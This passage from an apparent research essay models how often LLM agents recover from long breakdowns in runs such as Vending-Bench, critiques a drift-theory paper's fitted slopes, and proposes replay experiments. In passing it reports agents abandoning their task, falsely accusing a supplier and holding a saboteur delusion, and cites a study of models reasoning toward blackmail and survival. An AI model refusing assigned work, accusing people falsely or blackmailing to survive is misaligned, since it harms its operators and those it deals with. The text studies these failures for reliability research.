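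The broken agent's own model often writes the summary, too. The resets in the AI Village come close to testing the effect of this, because the agents write their own notes before each reset. Hundreds of resets did not end Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief in a saboteur. False statements in the Pokémon-playing agent's summary were also hard to correct. A single false line may even be harder to correct than thirty if the tool results that contradicted it are gone.

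The effect may therefore depend on the agent's state when the window fills up. If the agent has begun to doubt its belief, the summary may record the doubt and drop most of the earlier claims, but if it is still certain, the summary may present the belief as established fact. To test this, researchers could copy a broken agent just before compaction and let half of the copies summarise their own history. For the other half, a second model would write the summary using only the tool results and incoming messages. If only the second half recovered, it would mean that the agent's own account had kept the breakdown going.

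## Whether recovery can happen by chance

A broken agent might recover even if nothing about its situation changes. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software usually picks among them at random. Given the same text, the agent can therefore lament again on one try and check its inbox on the next. Self-conditioning could then help the agent recover, with each sensible message making the next one more likely to be sensible.

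Recovery could be much more likely if each sensible message makes the next one more likely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a broken agent writes a sensible message one time in ten, and recovery takes three in a row, such as opening the inbox, noticing a date and asking for a restock. If the messages are independent, the chance that the next three are all sensible is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If each sensible message raises the chance of another to one half, the chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 40.

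### A fixed chance of recovery per message

The simplest model has two states, working and broken, and a broken agent has the same chance *r* of recovering at every message. The chance that it is still broken after *n* messages is

(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

and the average wait is 1/*r* messages. The Gemini 2.0 Flash agent in Vending-Bench recovered 836 messages after it announced its failure, which suggests a rate of 1/836. At that rate, an agent would stay broken for 1,300 messages, as the o3-mini agent did, about 21% of the time.

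The Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent stayed broken for 685 messages after it refused to continue. The three runs together had one recovery in 836 + 1,300 + 685 = 2,821 messages.

| Outcome | Chance if *r* = 1/836 | Chance if *r* = 1/2,821 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini recovers within 836 messages | 63% | 26% |
| o3-mini stays broken for 1,300 messages | 21% | 63% |
| Sonnet stays broken for 685 messages | 44% | 78% |

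None of the outcomes in the last column is surprising, so one recovery and two failures don't prove that the Gemini run had a special trigger. Giving each run its own best-fitting rate makes the results only about 3.4 times as probable as they are with one shared rate, which is weak evidence that the runs differed.

These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of how often agents recover. Backlund and Petersson chose which traces to publish, and they don't say how many other runs recovered. Adding the 462 messages between the Claude 3.5 Haiku agent's two "nuclear" instructions would lower the pooled rate to one in 3,283. Even without the selection problem, a single recovery leaves the rate very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 110,000. The three agents also ran on different models, which may well have different rates. Roughly half of the messages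 were automatic reminders, so the chance of recovery per agent-written message would be about twice as high, but the percentages would stay the same.

### Whether the chance stays fixed

If the recovery rate is fixed, an agent is as likely to recover at its 800th broken message as at its tenth. Some evidence suggests that the chance falls at first. According to figures cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an early programming agent eventually got 90.5% of its edits to work, but only 57.2% once an attempt had failed.

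The chance of recovery may also depend on the kind of error. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) gives separate recovery rates for malformed tool calls, which the software reports as errors, and for well-formed calls with the wrong meaning, which it runs without reporting an error. The Haiku agent's false accusations against its supplier were errors in meaning.

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured the change directly in small, old models that had started repeating a passage word for word. At every word, the model gives a score to the next word of the loop and to each alternative. The smallest gap between the loop's word and its best competitor, Δ, marks the point in each repetition where the model is most likely to break out. When escape is rare, the chance of it during one repetition is roughly

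*e*<sup>−Δ/*T*</sup>

where *T* is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. The last column below applies this formula to Farid's median gaps for GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.5. The first value is only rough because escape is still common at that stage.

| Repetition | Smallest gap Δ | Approximate chance of escape |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.36 | 49% |
| 6th | 2.33 | 0.9% |
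| 20th | 3.63 | 0.07% |
| Fitted limit | 4.2 | 0.02% |

Each repetition makes the next one more likely, but this effect levels off, so the chance of escape never reaches zero. If breakdowns behave similarly, a fixed recovery rate describes an agent that has been broken for a long time fairly well, but underestimates the chance of an early recovery. Most chance recoveries would then happen within a few messages, before anyone would call the episode a breakdown, and the Gemini recovery would be unusually late.

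But escaping a loop doesn't necessarily restore sensible work. When Farid raised the temperature as soon as a loop began, the share of texts ending in a loop fell from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts remained repetitive. Farid attributes the repetition to the context, since temperature affects only the choice of the next word. The Sonnet agent was similarly repetitive, varying its wording but always concluding that the business was closed.

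Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found the same limit in models that reason before answering. Higher temperatures largely stopped the loops, but the smaller models still wrote much longer answers than the larger ones. In one case, they took a small model's text from just before its final loop and gave it to the larger model it had learned from. The larger model continued without looping, even though it always chose its most likely next word. So randomness can help only if the model gives a sensible continuation a reasonable probability, and a better model may not need it.

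Larger models in that study looped less often. Farid tested models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters and found that the larger ones needed a higher temperature to leave a loop. Stronger agents may break down less often but be harder to free when they do, though neither study tested agents.

### A steady level of drift

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, offer a more hopeful theory, in which something keeps pulling a drifting model back. They measure drift by comparing the model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, that reads the same conversation. If *q*(*y*) and *p*(*y*) are the probabilities that the tested model and the reference give to a possible next word *y*, the divergence at turn *t* is

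*D<sub>t</sub>* = Σ *q*(*y*) log [*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)]

It is 0 when the two models agree exactly. The theory says that the divergence changes from turn to turn through a systematic push *g*, random noise *η* and the effect *δ* of any reminder:

*D*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *D<sub>t</sub>* + *g*(*D<sub>t</sub>*) + *η<sub>t</sub>* − *δ<sub>t</sub>*

To estimate the push, the researchers fitted a straight line to the change in divergence as a function of its current level:

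*D*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *D<sub>t</sub>* = *a* + *bD<sub>t</sub>*

If *b* is negative, high divergence tends to fall and low divergence tends to rise. The expected change is zero at the equilibrium, −*a*/*b*. In one task, the models had to rewrite a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for an increasingly chatty style. Some runs included reminders of the original rules at turns 3 and 6.

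| Model | Slope *b*, no reminders | Slope *b*, reminders | Equilibrium, no reminders | Equilibrium, reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | −1.25 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | −1.05 | −1.01 | 14.8 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −1.43 | −2.44 | 20.4 | 17.6 |

Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slopes as a restoring force and the lower equilibria as the effect of the reminders. But the slope would be negative even if there were no force at all. Suppose that each turn's divergence is an independent random number with variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>. An unusually high value will then usually be followed by a lower one, simply because most values are lower. The slope is the covariance of the change with the current level, divided by the variance of the level:

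*b* = (0 − *σ*<sup>2</sup>) / *σ*<sup>2</sup> = −1

Four of the six slopes are within about 0.25 of −1, the slope expected from independent noise. With independent noise, the line should also explain half of the variation in the changes, and it explained 49.4% for GPT-4.1 and LLaMA-3.1-70B without reminders. A gradual pull would give a slope between −1 and 0. For instance, a slope of −0.2 would mean that the model closes a fifth of the gap at each turn.

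For LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders, the slope is −2.44, so a divergence one point above the equilibrium would be 1.44 points below it at the next turn and about 2.1 points above it at the one after. The swings would keep growing, so the model can't settle at the equilibrium of 17.6. Each conversation had only eight turns, apparently leaving seven points for each line, and a line through so few noisy points can easily have a misleading slope.

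A second task gives better evidence for the effect of reminders, because its result doesn't rely on the fitted lines. When models played customers of a shop or an airline, reminders of the customer's goal lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%.

This drift was mild compared with a breakdown. In the published example, the tested model wrote summaries that were too long but complied again after a reminder. A theory with a single equilibrium also cannot account for both a working agent and one that stays broken for 1,300 messages. If agents were always pulled back towards sensible work, the long breakdowns in Vending-Bench should have ended much sooner.

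### Quiet recoveries and runs that end early

Striking recoveries are more likely to be reported than dull ones. An agent that writes a story about its despair and then finds its goods makes a good excerpt, while one that repeats itself for five messages and carries on does not. Counts from other tests show that small recoveries are fairly common when the task is easy:

- In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), where models navigate a network of linked pages, Gemini 3 Pro went round in circles in 13% of easy tasks and recovered in 62% of those cases. In hard tasks the best recovery rate, Claude Opus 4.5's, was 12%, and most models were near zero.
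- *GTAGym* (2026) tests agents in a big-budget video game and counts a recovery when the agent finishes the task or makes progress twice in a row. Agents recovered in 179 of 565 error cases, or 31.7%. One kept turning its view left and right in a corridor, recognised that it was doing so, and walked on.

Agents recover much less often from silent errors. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) saved 129 moments just after an agent had made a real mistake, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line, and had 12 models continue from there. Without help, the models corrected the mistake in about 2% of runs. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected it in 21% and met all the requirements for a full recovery in 16%. Most of the models were continuing another model's run, so they may have had less reason to suspect a mistake than if they had made it themselves.

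These percentages can't replace the rate from Vending-Bench, because they concern short errors and count recoveries per case instead of per message. But they suggest that published stories are a poor guide to how often agents recover. Reporting only striking recoveries makes recovery from long breakdowns look more common than it is and hides how often agents recover from small problems.

Stopping runs early hides recoveries too. If a scaffold ends a run after 50 broken messages, an agent with a 1/836 chance of recovering at each message has only a 6% chance of recovering first. Vending-Bench stopped bankrupt agents, and the scaffold that Khanal and colleagues used stopped agents that repeated themselves. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes saving computing power in training by stopping a group of attempts at the same task if they all begin with the same actions. Such attempts are sometimes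 all on the right track and sometimes all stuck in the same loop, and stopping them means nobody learns whether any of the stuck ones would have got out.

### Restarting copies of a broken agent

Replaying many copies of a broken agent from one saved state can separate luck from a trigger if each group of copies differs in only one way. For the Gemini agent, saved just before message 1,002, the groups could look like this:

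| Change to the saved state | What it tests |
|---|---|
| None, only new random choices | How often the agent recovers by luck |
| Gloomy messages removed | Whether old turns kept it broken |
| Email about the delivery removed | Whether it needed this information |
| Reminder replaced by a request to check the storeroom | Whether a specific message helps |
| Note added saying that goods can arrive later in the day | Whether a better memory helps |
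| Irrelevant text of similar length added | Whether any disturbance helps |

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) provides software for such comparisons and treats the first group as the baseline. Repeating one choice also changes everything after it, so even an unimportant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which choosing again still changes the outcome. If nearly all copies of the Gemini agent started from message 1,080 recovered, but few started from message 1,000 did, whatever decided the recovery would lie between those two messages. Shah has validated the method only on artificial cases with known answers.

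*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why the group with irrelevant text is necessary. The researchers gave an agent an outdated description of its surroundings in a simulated household task. They then continued each run from the same state twice, once with an extra look around and once without. The look rescued ten of 67 runs that would otherwise have failed. When the researchers had the agent look but hid what it saw, eight of the same ten runs still succeeded. In a larger set of 106 tasks, the full look rescued 17 runs and ruined 10. The model always chose its most likely word, so the differences did not come from random word choice, but a small disturbance still changed the course of many runs. An email could end a breakdown in the same way, regardless of its content.

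The number of copies needed depends on the recovery rate. Suppose that each copy runs for 200 more messages and that a real trigger doubles the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly these numbers:

| Rate without the trigger | Recover without it | Recover with it | Copies per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/836 | 21% | 38% | 120 |
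| 1/2,821 | 7% | 13% | 350 |

Existing experiments are often much smaller. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) restarted agents from 12 failed states and tried three remedies with three models, eight times each. Success was so rare that the remedies often tied at zero. Even 512 runs of each remedy were too few to meet their stricter standard for naming the best one when success rates differed by six percentage points.

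Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing so far to the decisive test, using programming agents, in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They rebuilt the state of the computer at many steps of 47 failed runs and let the agent continue from each step with new random choices and nothing added, for a total of 15,576 continuations. All the runs came from tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, so luck mattered a great deal at the start. But every run had a point after which the chance of success was below 15%, with 95% confidence at each point tested. Only two runs later showed a rise in the chance of success larger than sampling noise could explain.

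This suggests that runs seldom recover by chance once they have gone far enough wrong, but it doesn't rule out recovery at the rate seen in the Gemini run. The agents had at most 100 steps. With 50 steps left, or about 100 messages, a rate of 1/836 per message would give an 11% chance of recovery, which is below the 15% limit.

Shen and colleagues also asked four strong models to read the transcripts and mark the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers on failed runs picked the step where the chance of success fell most. Reading the Gemini transcript is therefore probably not a reliable way to find what caused Gemini's recovery.

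An agent's own explanation may not be reliable either. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning in which models decided to blackmail someone and generated 100 new continuations from each sentence. Statements about the model's wish to survive had almost no effect on the decision. The Gemini agent's remark about the date could likewise be a comment on a change already under way. Macar and colleagues also found that sentences written by hand usually affected the outcome less than sentences the model might have produced itself. A replay with a story rewritten by a researcher might therefore underestimate how much the original story mattered.

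*Lost in Recovery* (2026) restarted failed computer-use agents five times each from several earlier points. Dokme and colleagues ran agents from the same saved state with different help, usually once for each combination. None of these experiments began with an agent that had been deluded for hundreds of messages.

Such a test would be affordable. At the higher recovery rate, a group of 120 copies would use about 300 million tokens and produce 24,000 messages, the same number as 12 full Vending-Bench runs. The 25 replays per model in Andon Labs' radio-station experiment would be too few to detect a doubling of either rate.
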